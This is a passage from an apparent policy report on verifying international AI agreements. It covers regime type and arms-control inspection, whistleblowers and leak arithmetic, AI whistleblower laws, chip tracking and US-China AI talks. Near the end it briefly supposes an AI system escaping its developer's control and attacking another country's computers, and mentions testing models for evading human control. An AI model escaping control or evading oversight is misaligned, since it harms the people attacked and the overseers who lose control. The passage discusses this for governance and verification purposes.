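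Risse (2024), in *External threats and state support for arms control*, used this measure to test the common belief that states under threat oppose arms control. He found that disputes and rivalries between states had no significant effect on support. Threats may not matter, or two effects may cancel out, because a treaty restrains the threatened state but also its enemy. The result does not rule out the weakness explanation, since a state can face a dangerous rival and still be the stronger of the two.

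A later study by Risse bears more directly on military weakness. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *New research on interstate rivalry and state support for arms control*, the study found that states that are not major powers support arms control less if they have a major power as a rival. Major powers with major-power rivals show no such drop. Risse attributes this difference to major powers' ability to shape negotiations, which lets them avoid limits on their own weapons while imposing heavier limits on their rivals.

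That supports the idea that power matters, but not for the reason that worried the Admiralty. A weak state may vote against a treaty because the terms are unfair, even if verification would reveal nothing. The finding also doesn't help much with China. Although China describes itself as the weaker party, most scholars count it as one of seven major powers, the group in which Risse found no substantial effect.

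Risse also conducted what the Peace Research Center Prague describes as the first global statistical study of liberal democracy and support for arms control. More democratic states supported conventional arms control whoever proposed it, but supported nuclear arms control only when democracies led the effort.

Regime type therefore seems to matter here, though not as the simple version of the theory predicts. If democracies were just more willing to accept restraint, it should not matter who proposed it. Alliances may explain part of the result. Many democracies rely on American nuclear weapons for protection, and many nuclear disarmament proposals come from governments outside that alliance system. A democracy that votes against such a proposal may be protecting its alliance.

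Risse also argues in the dissertation that governments facing civil war should be more favourable to limits on conventional weapons, because fewer weapons could make the war shorter and less deadly. A threatened ruler may therefore like some kinds of arms control, but it does not follow that the same ruler would accept foreign inspectors in the presidential guard's barracks.

### Asking officials about treaties

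Votes show what governments say in public. In *Regime Type and State Compliance in International Cooperation*, Schmid, Tallberg and Koliev instead propose to ask the officials who design and carry out treaties. They write that nobody has systematically investigated whether autocracies are less likely than democracies to comply with international rules.

The sample is about 2,000 senior bureaucrats from ten countries, both democracies and autocracies, who work in ten policy areas. Each official would read descriptions of hypothetical treaties and indicate whether they would prefer to comply. The treaties would differ in their subject, the values they express, how the parties enforce them, and how well other democracies and autocracies comply. Because the researchers vary these features themselves, they can estimate how much each one matters.

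The conference abstract by Schmid and colleagues gives expectations, not results. They expect officials in democracies to favour compliance more than officials in autocracies, especially when a treaty concerns social and political reform. They expect the difference to shrink when a treaty is mainly technical, respects state autonomy, and most other autocracies already comply with it. If they are right, that would be a reason to write an agreement on compute as a set of technical limits and leave political values out of it.

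Even clear results should be interpreted cautiously. Officials in an autocracy may not feel free to answer honestly, and the people who decide whether to let inspectors into a military site are usually generals or heads of government. Complying with a treaty is also different from letting foreigners check whether a country is complying.

### Differences among autocracies

The sharpest statistical contrast is between kinds of autocracy, and it comes from research on military threats. A leader who makes a public threat and then backs down may be punished at home, and other states should take the threat more seriously if they know this. A politburo or a junta can punish a leader in this way, just as voters can, although political scientists had long assumed that democracies had an advantage in making credible threats. Khrushchev's colleagues, for example, removed him in 1964, and he did not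 learn of the plot in time because he did not control the secret police.

Personalist rulers are much less vulnerable to their own officials than other autocrats are. They control the security services and hand out the top jobs, so officials are afraid to conspire and have a lot to lose if the ruler falls. Threats made by personalist rulers should therefore be less believable than those of other autocrats.

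Data on military disputes between 1946 and 1999 support this. The measure is whether the target of a threat or use of force responded with military action. A target that believes the threat should do so less often. The table shows the estimated chance of such a response after allowing for other differences such as relative power, distance, alliances and the issue in dispute.

| Government making the threat | Chance that the target responds with force |
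|---|---|
| Stable democracy | About 27 per cent |
| Single-party state | About 27 per cent |
| Military regime | About 37 per cent |
| New democracy | About 44 per cent |
| Personalist regime | About 48 per cent |

The estimate for personalist regimes differed from the one for stable democracies by a statistically significant amount, but the estimates for single-party and military regimes did not. In this respect, single-party regimes look more like democracies than like personalist regimes.

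Personalist rule also seems to affect how states make and keep international agreements. Party-based regimes under a single dominant "boss" are more likely than democracies to enter these agreements but less likely to comply with them. Counting signatures would therefore make these regimes look unusually cooperative.

None of this research measures inspection directly. Colleagues who would punish a ruler for a failed bluff might not punish him for secretly breaking a treaty, since they may have approved the cheating. But the research does fit Iraq, where Saddam Hussein's personal control of the security services helps explain which sites he closed. China is harder to classify because it is formally a party-state, but Xi Jinping has far more personal control over it than his recent predecessors had. The reassuring figure for single-party states may therefore not apply to it.

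### Political change as an opening

Regime type and military strength usually change slowly, but arms control agreements often come suddenly. Vaynman argues in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) that agreements become more likely when domestic political change, such as a new leader, a reshuffled cabinet or public unrest, makes a rival less predictable. She counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, slightly more than the number of wars between states.

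This is surprising, because uncertainty normally makes governments more cautious. Vaynman argues that certainty can also prevent an agreement, since agreements are mainly useful to governments that are unsure how their rivals will behave. A government that is sure its rival will cheat sees no point in negotiating, and one that is sure its rival will behave well doesn't need a formal agreement.

As an invented example, suppose a government gains 10 from an agreement if its rival complies and loses 10 if the rival cheats. Monitoring reduces the loss from cheating to 4, but the government loses 1 through spending and exposed secrets. Without any restraint, the government gets 0.

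| Estimated chance that the rival would cheat | Value without monitoring | Value with monitoring | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | −8 | −3.6 | No agreement |
| 60 per cent | −2 | 0.6 | Agreement with monitoring |
| 30 per cent | 4 | 4.8 | Agreement with monitoring |
| 10 per cent | 8 | 7.6 | Informal restraint |

If a hostile rival gets a new leader, a government's estimate of the chance that the rival will cheat might fall from 90 to 60 per cent. The government still thinks cheating is more likely than not, but a monitored agreement is now worth trying. Vaynman calls this "risking" and expects such agreements to have intrusive monitoring. If trouble in a friendly country raises the estimate from 10 to 30 per cent, the government has a reason to replace an informal understanding with a written agreement. Vaynman calls this "hedging" and expects lighter monitoring, such as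 exchanges of information.

Vaynman's main example of risking is the 1987 missile treaty. That September, American officials were still arguing about whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate. Gorbachev's advisers had been studying Reagan's falling popularity, the Iran–Contra scandal and the Republican losses in the 1986 elections. In her 2014 dissertation, which grew into the book, Vaynman tested the theory on agreements between adversaries from 1816 to 2007. Leadership changes and public unrest each made an agreement more likely, after she controlled for other causes. As she had predicted, the kind of monitoring depended on the two states' past relations.

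Her theory is attractive here because it can explain why a state's policy on inspection changes while its regime type stays the same. The same pattern appears under different kinds of government. The book's cases include India and Pakistan in 1999, after changes of leadership in both countries, and Egypt and Israel in 1979, after food riots in Egypt and an election in Israel.

There are two reasons for caution. First, a new leader may change what a country wants as well as make it less predictable, as Gorbachev did, and the two effects are hard to separate. Second, political change can also end agreements, as when Donald Trump replaced Barack Obama and left the nuclear deal with Iran. A study of when states sign agreements will count the agreements that an election makes possible but not those that a later election ends. Democracies probably produce more of both because they change leaders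 more often.

### Why votes and ratifications can mislead

Researchers use votes and ratifications because every government leaves a public record of them, but both are weak evidence of whether a government would admit inspectors. A government gives up almost nothing by voting for a General Assembly resolution, because the resolution is not binding and nobody checks compliance, so it can vote for disarmament every year and still keep its bases closed.

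Ratification is more serious, but treaties differ widely in what they require. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspectors, and violated it on a huge scale. The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, then passed a law that lets the president turn inspectors away. A table of ratifications would record both cases the same way.

The dates can also mislead, so researchers would have to read both countries' Additional Protocols with the IAEA to compare their openness. The American protocol allows more access than the Chinese one, although China's entered into force in 2002, seven years earlier. China's mainly covers dealings with countries that have no nuclear weapons, while the United States accepts the standard protocol in full, apart from an exclusion for activities that affect national security.

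Compliance rates also have a selection problem. Governments tend to join agreements they already expect to keep, and to negotiate inspections down to a level they can tolerate. A high compliance rate may therefore show that the inspections were easy to accept. Britain in the 1930s would have scored well on compliance with naval treaties because those treaties did not require it to open its stores to inspection.

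### Which explanation fits better

Neither military weakness nor regime type is enough by itself to explain who resists transparency. Weakness accounts well for Britain's position, Khrushchev's refusals and China's traditional argument, but not for the American refusal in 2001. The simple division between democracies and autocracies explains less, because democracies disagreed with each other about inspection in both the 1930s and 2001, and the Soviet Union accepted inspectors under one-party rule.

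In each refusal, inspectors would have seen something that the government thought others could use against it. For Britain this was a shortage of supplies, for the United States it was secret research, and for Saddam Hussein it was the arrangements that kept him alive. Weakness is one common source of such secrets, and regime type can add others, especially under censorship or personalist rule. On this reading, weakness and regime type each partly explain the refusals, but the size of each effect is unknown. Almost any government that refuses can point to some secret, so the idea is testable only if researchers identify the secrets before they know whether the government refused.

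Researchers have not yet compared democracies and autocracies of similar military strength that received similar requests for access to similar sites, and existing data sets are not built for this. *Trust but Quantify* (Miars, Riley and colleagues, 2026) scores 31 arms control agreements on how demanding their verification is, using features such as how far inspectors can go, how independent they are and whether visits happen automatically. These scores would help researchers find equally intrusive requests, but they describe treaties, so every member of a treaty gets the same score however it treats the inspectors.

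Researchers would need a record of each inspection request that lists the kind of site, what else was there, how long the host took to reply, and which areas it kept closed. The Vienna Document, which extended the Stockholm system of military inspections in Europe, may be the best place to start because its members have ranged from Britain to Belarus. Few governments refuse these inspections outright, so delays and closed areas would be more informative than refusals.

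If democracies gave full access in 80 per cent of cases and autocracies in 60 per cent, a study would need about 80 independent requests to each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Repeated requests to one country are not independent, so in practice it would need more. It would also need some strong autocracies and some weak democracies that lack a powerful ally to protect them, and there are few of either.

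## Whistleblowers and citizens as a source of verification

A government that keeps inspectors out still has to hide any violation of an AI agreement from its own people, some of whom must build and run the secret data centre. Societal verification relies on these insiders, and on other citizens, journalists and independent researchers, to detect violations. It needs no new hardware, but it probably depends more on regime type than any other verification method does.

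### A duty to report one's own government

In 1946, the physicist Leo Szilard suggested a role for citizens in verification, according to the Princeton workshop report *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* (2023). Lewis Bohn, an analyst at RAND, developed the idea in the 1950s. RAND's *Psychological inspection* (1960) describes looking for violations "in people, not in places". Bohn wanted treaties to require every government to criminalize hiding violations from the international inspectors. The lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn added rewards and asylum for informants.

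Melman (1958) called this "inspection by the people" in *Inspection for Disarmament*. He reasoned that a secret missile force would need thousands of workers, any one of whom could expose it. Citizens would write to the inspectors by ordinary post, and the inspectors would keep mailing themselves test letters from around the country to check for tampering.

When pollsters surveyed six democracies in 1958, the share of people who said they would report secret weapons work ranged from 50 per cent in Britain to 83 per cent in Japan. But Portnoy (1971), in *Arms Control Procedure*, points out that the question was about "someone" making forbidden weapons, and that many people may not have taken this to include their own government.

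Rotblat (1993), a physicist, revived the proposal after the Cold War in *Societal Verification*. He also wanted scientists to watch for colleagues who suddenly changed jobs or stopped publishing, which could work for AI researchers too. Negotiators of the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons did not agree to a "Rotblat clause" protecting citizens who report violations. However, Koopmanschap and Barten found whistleblower protections in five of the eight proposals for controlling AI that they compared, including the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

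### The chance that somebody talks

Suppose N people share a secret for T years, and each has a chance p of disclosing it in any given year. If they act independently:

chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − p)^(N × T)

If 500 people work on a secret AI project for five years, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of exposing it in any year, the chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.999^2,500, or about 92 per cent. If the yearly chance is 0.01 per cent, the total falls to about 22 per cent. Nobody knows which rate is closer to the truth for such a project.

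Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, used three exposed American scandals, including the mass surveillance that Edward Snowden revealed, to estimate the yearly chance that each person who knows a secret will leak it. The estimates range from about 0.0004 to 0.0245 per cent, which would give a secret known to 500 people a 1 to 46 per cent chance of leaking within five years. The lowest estimate is probably too low, because it assumes that all 30,000 employees of the National Security Agency knew about the surveillance. But Grimes could only use secrets that came out, which pushes the estimates up. All three cases are also American, so they provide little evidence about countries where leaking is more dangerous.

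Grimes acknowledges in a later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, that independence is a generous assumption. People on a secret project go through the same vetting and often share the same beliefs and fears, so whole projects tend to be discreet or leaky. Suppose the yearly leak rate per person is 0.19 per cent in half of all projects and 0.01 per cent in the other half. The average rate is still 0.1 per cent, but the average chance that a project leaks falls from 92 to 61 per cent. A government that planned to cheat would also choose staff who put its project in the discreet half.

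Portnoy adds that people willing to talk also need a safe channel, must recognise the violation, and must report to someone who can check it. If only 100 of the 500 people realise that their work breaks the agreement, the 92 per cent falls to 39 per cent.

AI projects have involved enough people for whistleblowing to matter. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's first Gemini models, excluding most of the people who built and supplied the data centres. But AI can now do more of this work. Cutting a project from 500 people to 50 reduces the chance of a leak about as much as making each person ten times less likely to leak. Baker and colleagues suggest that governments could require developers to train AI systems that do engineering work to report violations. A cheating state could remove that training, but it would need someone to do so, and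 that person could report it.

### Vanunu, Mirzayanov and the Iranian exiles

In 1985 Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Dimona, photographed the underground plant that visiting American scientists had missed in the 1960s. The Sunday Times of London published his account in October 1986, about 20 years after Israel finished the plant. American intelligence agencies had long been convinced that Israel had the bomb, but Vanunu's evidence added new detail and suggested that Israel had enough plutonium for 100 to 200 weapons, far more than most outsiders had assumed.

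Days before publication, an Israeli agent lured Vanunu from London to Rome, where other agents drugged him and shipped him to Israel. Israel, a democracy, tried him in a closed court and imprisoned him for 18 years, more than 11 of them in solitary confinement. After his release in 2004, the government barred him from leaving the country and later jailed him again for meeting foreigners.

Vanunu said that about 150 people had access to the underground plant. If that was true throughout its first 21 years, there was one public disclosure in roughly 3,150 person-years, or about 0.03 per cent per person per year, slightly above the top of Grimes's range. One case is a very shaky basis for a rate, but it suggests that 0.1 per cent may be too optimistic for a well-guarded project, even in a democracy.

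Vil Mirzayanov was a chemist at a Moscow chemical weapons institute, where he worked on keeping foreign spies from detecting traces of its research. In September 1992 he and a colleague, Lev Fedorov, revealed in the newspaper Moscow News that the institute had developed a new class of nerve agents, now known as Novichok, and had continued the work while Moscow was negotiating a ban on chemical weapons. The programme was by then about 20 years old. It is unclear how much Western intelligence services already knew, but German intelligence reportedly obtained a sample only later in the 1990s.

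Russian security officers arrested Mirzayanov that October. He spent a total of a few weeks in jail. Prosecutors dropped the case in March 1994, and he moved to the United States. Governments were slow to use what he had told them. The members of the Chemical Weapons Convention did not add Novichok agents to its lists of controlled chemicals until 2019, after one was used in an attack in the English city of Salisbury.

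In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exile group that wanted to overthrow the government, announced that Iran was building secret nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak. Natanz turned out to be an enrichment plant. Construction had begun only a year or two earlier, although Iran's secret work on centrifuges dated from the 1980s. American intelligence was reportedly already watching Natanz. The group credited its own network inside Iran, but some journalists have reported that the information came from Israeli intelligence. No insider has publicly come forward, so outsiders don't know whether there was one, or what happened to them. Whatever its source, the disclosure put pressure on Iran to let the IAEA visit, which it did in February 2003.

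These cases do not show that democracies leak sooner. Israel kept its secret about as long as Moscow did, and punished the man who revealed it much more harshly. The best evidence that regime type matters is Mirzayanov's career. He had worked at the institute since the 1960s but began to speak out only in 1991, as Soviet censorship was collapsing. Under closed regimes, insiders may have to flee before they can talk, as Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel did. The Soviet germ weapons scientist Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain in 1989 and gave Western governments a much fuller account of that programme than they had before.

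Punishment doesn't deter everyone. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) finds that at least 87 per cent of the whistleblowers it examined acted for apparently moral reasons, while 57 to 67 per cent suffered retaliation. Only 13 per cent reported anonymously, but the cases came from public lists, which would miss many anonymous whistleblowers and everyone who kept quiet after seeing what happened to somebody like Vanunu.

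### Whom AI workers may tell

Several laws now protect AI workers who report dangers or breaches to authorities in their own country, but none protects an employee who tells a rival government or a new international inspectorate about a secret project.

| Law | Whom it protects | Who may receive the report | Foreign or international bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in effect from January 2026 | Staff of frontier developers who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | State attorney general, federal authorities, certain people in the company | Not included |
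| EU AI Act, with protection for reports from August 2026 | People who learn of breaches through their work | The employer, national authorities and EU bodies, or the public in some cases | EU bodies only |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill introduced in May 2025 | Employees and contractors who report AI security flaws or violations | The employer, federal authorities and Congress | Not included |
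| Chinese rules on cybersecurity and generative AI | People who report breaches to the authorities | Chinese authorities | Not included, and often a crime |

The Californian law applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. According to Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than that to train, so another company that trained only models of that size would fall outside the law. The federal bill would cover more people and stop employers from using contracts to make them give up their rights. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the new Congress meets in January 2027.

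The EU's Whistleblower Directive requires confidential channels and protection from retaliation, and the AI Act extends it to breaches of the Act, as *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* (2026) explains. The EU's AI Office opened its own reporting channel in November 2025. This system is the closest existing model for reporting to an international body, because an engineer in France can go to an authority in Brussels. But the AI Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military or national security purposes, which is where a government would probably put a forbidden project.

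China encourages some whistleblowing. In 2019 its State Council called for rewards and strict protection for insiders who report serious violations, and the 2023 rules on generative AI let users complain to regulators. These channels help the government police companies, but they are of little use for exposing a project that the government itself ordered. Giving state secrets or intelligence to a foreign organisation can bring life imprisonment, or death in the gravest cases. A 2023 amendment widened the counter-espionage law to cover other documents and data related to national security.

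For secret military work, the United States and China differ less than they appear to. An American who told foreign inspectors about a classified AI project could face prosecution under the Espionage Act, and whistleblower laws for intelligence staff protect reports to inspectors general and Congress, not to foreign inspectors. But Congress and the press can sometimes act against the president, whereas no Chinese institution can openly investigate the party leadership.

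An AI treaty would therefore need something like Bohn's clause, requiring each party to change its secrecy laws so that reporting a violation to the inspectors is not a crime. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) also calls for protecting whistleblowers across borders. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds that leaders should publicly declare secret frontier projects a serious offence, even when a superior orders them. A leader could still give such an order, but subordinates would have more reason to hesitate.

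The inspectorate would also have to cope with hoaxes, including false reports that a cheating government sends to discredit the system. Rotblat would have ignored anonymous reports for this reason, whereas *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* recommends anonymous channels. For AI, anonymity seems worth the extra false alarms, because inspectors can check a tip about a building without knowing who sent it. Portnoy suggested first showing reports to the rival power, which could compare them with its own intelligence. That would filter out many hoaxes but also make the inspectorate look like part of the rival's spy service.

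### Tracking data centres from outside

People with no inside knowledge can help find large data centres, as Epoch AI's catalogue shows. Neighbours help too, since they notice construction, noise and new power lines. Bansak (2012) reported a more ambitious idea from the American arms control official Rose Gottemoeller, that sensors in citizens' phones could help detect treaty violations.

Steady electricity use is another clue, because a data centre draws nearly the same power day and night, but so do cold stores, telephone exchanges and cryptocurrency mines. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines in the country, with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 MW. Without access to the buildings, it would be hard to tell a mine from an AI cluster by their electricity bills.

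A closed state can also keep such records secret or falsify them. Some useful data does get out, and foreign economists have compared China's official growth figures with its energy use. But Wasil and colleagues note that a state could hide a data centre's power consumption by putting it inside a power station, or could build one underground and release its heat into a large body of water.

Who does the tracking also matters. *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* observes that most independent analysts work in the United States and Western Europe, and tend to study countries their own governments already worry about. Chinese sites therefore attract foreign researchers who are already suspicious but have poor records. American sites have much better records, which Chinese analysts can read from Beijing. A Chinese researcher who published a map of China's sites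 might be breaking the law.

### What an open society gives away

An open country gives its rival much of this information without getting anything in return. That makes its compliance easier to believe but weakens its bargaining position, because it cannot trade what the rival already has. The rival may also learn from permits and news reports how fast the country is building.

The Cold War writers thought closed states would need more formal inspection to compensate. Melman expected inspectors in the Soviet sphere to do almost all the work themselves, and Rotblat wanted "much more vigilance" in countries that were not democracies. In 1971 Portnoy proposed a ban on testing and deploying missiles with several warheads. Under the ban, outside monitoring of tests would have been the main check on the Soviet Union, and openness the main check on the United States.

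Suppose, using invented numbers, that each side wants a 50 per cent chance of detecting a secret project within a year. Foreign intelligence has a 20 per cent chance of finding it in either country. Citizens and journalists have a 30 per cent chance in the open country but only 3 per cent in the closed one. If these chances are independent, inspectors need an 11 per cent chance of finding it in the open country and 36 per cent in the closed one. Equal confidence therefore requires more inspection of the autocracy, so the extra inspection need not be a punishment for its politics.

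Chinese negotiators could fairly reply that 30 per cent may be far too high, since Israel's openness did not expose Dimona for decades and the United States has classified programmes. If the true figure were 10 per cent, inspectors would need a 31 per cent chance of detecting a violation in the open country, nearly as much as in the closed one. It would also be hard to persuade China to accept a treaty that assumed democracies leak secrets.

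Applying the same rule to both sides and letting the burden differ might be better. For instance, any country that let outsiders check its chip records and the electricity use of its large industrial sites could receive fewer short-notice visits. A closed state could then choose between publishing more and admitting more inspectors. The 1987 missile treaty also gave both sides the same duties, though the Soviet Union had far more sites to open.

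Some writers have doubted that autocracies would produce fewer informants. Portnoy cites the argument that Soviet rule would create more, because more people would resent it. Khrushchev said in 1960 that he was ready to sign an agreement turning whole populations into inspectors, but he risked little by saying so because nobody was going to hold him to it. Resentment may explain some defections, but it does not give people who stay a safe way to report.

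### Interviews under protection

Private interviews could provide that. Baker and colleagues propose that each state regularly send AI staff to a nearby building that the inspectors control. All visits would last the same amount of time, so that nobody stood out as an informant. Employees could use a supervised computer to read what their employer had declared about their work, then tell the inspectors whether it was true. The two sides would agree on the questions in advance, to stop inspectors from using the interviews to seek trade secrets.

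If such interviews raised the closed country's figure from 3 per cent to 15, inspectors there would need a 26 per cent chance of finding the project instead of 36. That gain depends on whether people believe they would be protected.

In November 2002 the UN Security Council gave weapons inspectors in Iraq the right to interview Iraqis without officials present and to take them and their families abroad. Many scientists would still speak only with a government witness or a tape recorder in the room, and the inspectors took nobody out of the country before the war. Iraq had no stockpiles of banned weapons to reveal, so the scientists may simply have feared that their government would suspect them of revealing something. Interviews that every employee must attend would reduce this problem, because going to one would no longer look like a choice.

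A cheating state would also leave the staff of a hidden project off the list. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing the list with publications and social media, and testing whether interviewees know what their jobs require. Inspectors could also ask interviewees about colleagues who had disappeared from view, much as Rotblat wanted scientists to do. This should work better for finding well-known researchers than electricians.

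*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* goes further and proposes research into lie detection and sting operations to catch people willing to join secret projects. Baker and colleagues agree that a reliable lie detector would make interviews more useful, but decline to recommend developing one because governments could abuse it. Their caution seems right, since a closed autocracy could use one to find out which of its employees had talked to the inspectors.

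## The United States and China on verifying AI, 2025 to 2026

The United States and China have never inspected each other's AI data centres, so nobody has seen how either would respond to a serious request. The closest thing to a test came in July 2025, when Chinese regulators objected that American chips might be able to report their location.

### The H20 summons

Nvidia designed the H20 AI chip to be weak enough for the United States to allow its sale to China. The Trump administration blocked sales in April 2025 and allowed them again in mid-July. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain possible "backdoors" in the chip, or hidden ways for an outsider to get in. According to Tang (2025), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*, the regulator cited unnamed American experts who had supposedly said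 that Nvidia had mature technology for tracking its chips and shutting them down remotely. It also cited American lawmakers who wanted trackers on exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors for remote access or control.

Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates the regulator's statement, which contained no technical evidence. But the concern had some basis. A week earlier, the White House had told officials in its AI Action Plan to explore location checks "to ensure that the chips are not in countries of concern". China's Ministry of State Security also warned on 21 July that foreign manufacturers might use backdoors to collect data, and suggested that people in sensitive posts use Chinese chips.

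The summons itself posed little risk to Nvidia, since the likely fine was at most 500,000 yuan, or about $70,000. A formal security review would have been much worse. In 2023 the same regulator took less than two months to fail the American memory maker Micron in such a review, and some operators of important Chinese infrastructure then had to remove Micron's products.

Beijing also had a commercial motive. American officials had said publicly that selling the H20 would help hold back Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese competitor. In *Zero tolerance for chips with security risks* (Ma, 2025), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, the head of a Chinese industry association predicted that security fears would speed up the adoption of Chinese chips. Either motive could explain the summons, so it is poor evidence of which mattered more.

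### The Chip Security Act

The American proposal behind the dispute was the Chip Security Act, which Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, introduced in May 2025. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. That version would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported advanced chips, so that officials could tell whether someone had diverted them to a forbidden destination.

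Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, statements by companies and electronic "pings" as options for verifying a chip's location. In a ping, a server at a known location sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds must be less than about 1,000 kilometres from the server. A slower reply doesn't prove that the chip is farther away, because network congestion also causes delays. Pings also can't show what a chip is computing.

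Rehman, a blogger without legal training, points out that the bill describes inspections as "periodic" but does not require them to be random. A smuggler who knew the date could return the chips for the inspection. The bill would also allow, but not require, the Commerce Department to keep a record of where every exported advanced chip is and who uses it. Rehman thinks such a record could later help verify a treaty, but the record would not cover chips in American data centres or chips that China makes itself.

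The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Foster said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could do the tracking. He is promoting the bill and Nvidia did not confirm his account, but the company's later conduct makes it more believable. On 30 November Nvidia said it would require foreign "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to use its Fleet Intelligence tool to help combat smuggling (Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Some of the American tracking that Beijing expected is therefore now arriving, though this does not contradict Nvidia's denial in 2025, since a tool that customers knowingly run is not a backdoor.

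By 4 December 2026 the bill was close to becoming law. The day before, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott had signalled support for the first time for adding it and other chip measures to the annual defence bill (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed, and that Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. Another of the chip measures would stop Nvidia from selling its Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months.

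### A tracker from a rival

The H20 dispute is weak evidence of whether China would accept mutual monitoring. The American trackers are meant to keep chips away from China, and the information would go to an American company and the American government. China would learn nothing about American chips and would get no American promise of restraint. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state that opens itself to monitoring without getting a deal in return only becomes more vulnerable, so any kind of government should refuse.

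Suppose a government that would reject mutual monitoring always objects to a rival's tracker, while one that would accept mutual monitoring objects 90 per cent of the time. An observer who put the chance that China would reject mutual monitoring at 50 per cent before the summons should have raised it to only 53 per cent afterwards.

The United States has treated Chinese equipment much the same way. In 2018 Congress barred federal agencies from buying equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, and in November 2022 American regulators stopped approving their new products for sale. The defence bill that the House passed in July 2026 would also bar the Pentagon from buying certain Chinese-made silicon carbide chips. Ripon Advance's *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026) describes that ban as a way to build up American suppliers and counter Chinese subsidies,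 so American restrictions have also mixed security with industrial policy.

The two governments followed different procedures. Congress debated the 2018 restrictions openly, and Huawei challenged them in an American court, although it lost. China's regulator summoned Nvidia, citing experts it did not name. Regime type seems to have affected how each government restricted the other's technology more than whether it did so, since Congress would probably also reject a Chinese tracker on chips in Virginia.

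### What the two governments have agreed

Before 2026 the two governments had agreed on very little about AI. In November 2024 they said that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) suggested building on this with an official dialogue about military AI.

The May 2026 summit in Beijing produced an official AI dialogue. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that China announced the dialogue as a formal result of the summit, while the United States issued no matching statement. That July, over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the American government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination.

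The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggested that the two countries use the talks to share information about new threats and about how to test models for dangerous abilities, such as discovering new pathogens or evading human control. The Institute for Progress wanted them to go further and prepare verification measures together.

In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng held talks ahead of a summit in Washington. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, had wanted the talks to lead to a joint presidential statement on AI. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping then met for three days and agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November. It also says that the summit produced no major breakthroughs and that the Chinese statement had few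 details.

| Date | Commitment | Verification |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | None |
| May 2026 | An official dialogue on AI, announced by Beijing | None announced |
| September 2026 | A channel for AI-related incidents | None announced |
| September 2026 | A dialogue on AI in November | None announced, though officials could discuss it there |
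| September 2026 | A planned memorandum on military crisis communications | None announced |

Trump left for China again on 18 November (McFaul, *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, 2026) and met Xi in Shenzhen. Days earlier, the Commerce Department had closed a loophole that let Chinese developers rent American computing power in data centres abroad (Rhodium Group, *Recursive Self-Denial*, 2026). The Shenzhen meeting does not appear to have produced any verification commitment.

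The incident channel could still help if an AI system escaped its developer's control and attacked computers in the other country, because a quick explanation might stop that country from treating the attack as deliberate. But the government receiving the explanation would have no agreed way to check it, and the other side could choose not to report an incident at all. The channel is weak evidence that inspection will follow. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, more than 20 years before Soviet leaders admitted foreign military inspectors.

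### Amodei, Anthropic and Beijing's reply

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed slowing AI development in three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its own employees, so they could check that it was keeping its safety commitments. Companies in democracies would then agree on common standards and limits. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible", while taking the difficulty of verification seriously. Amodei did not insist on this order.

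The evaluators are the most concrete part of the plan, and Anthropic has since begun working with some. American officials and the public might trust them, but Beijing would have little reason to rely on evaluators invited in by an American company. It would probably want to help choose them.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei welcomed the incident channel and again called for coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls". Amodei also rejected a complete pause, partly on the grounds that authoritarian states must not be the first to build powerful AI.

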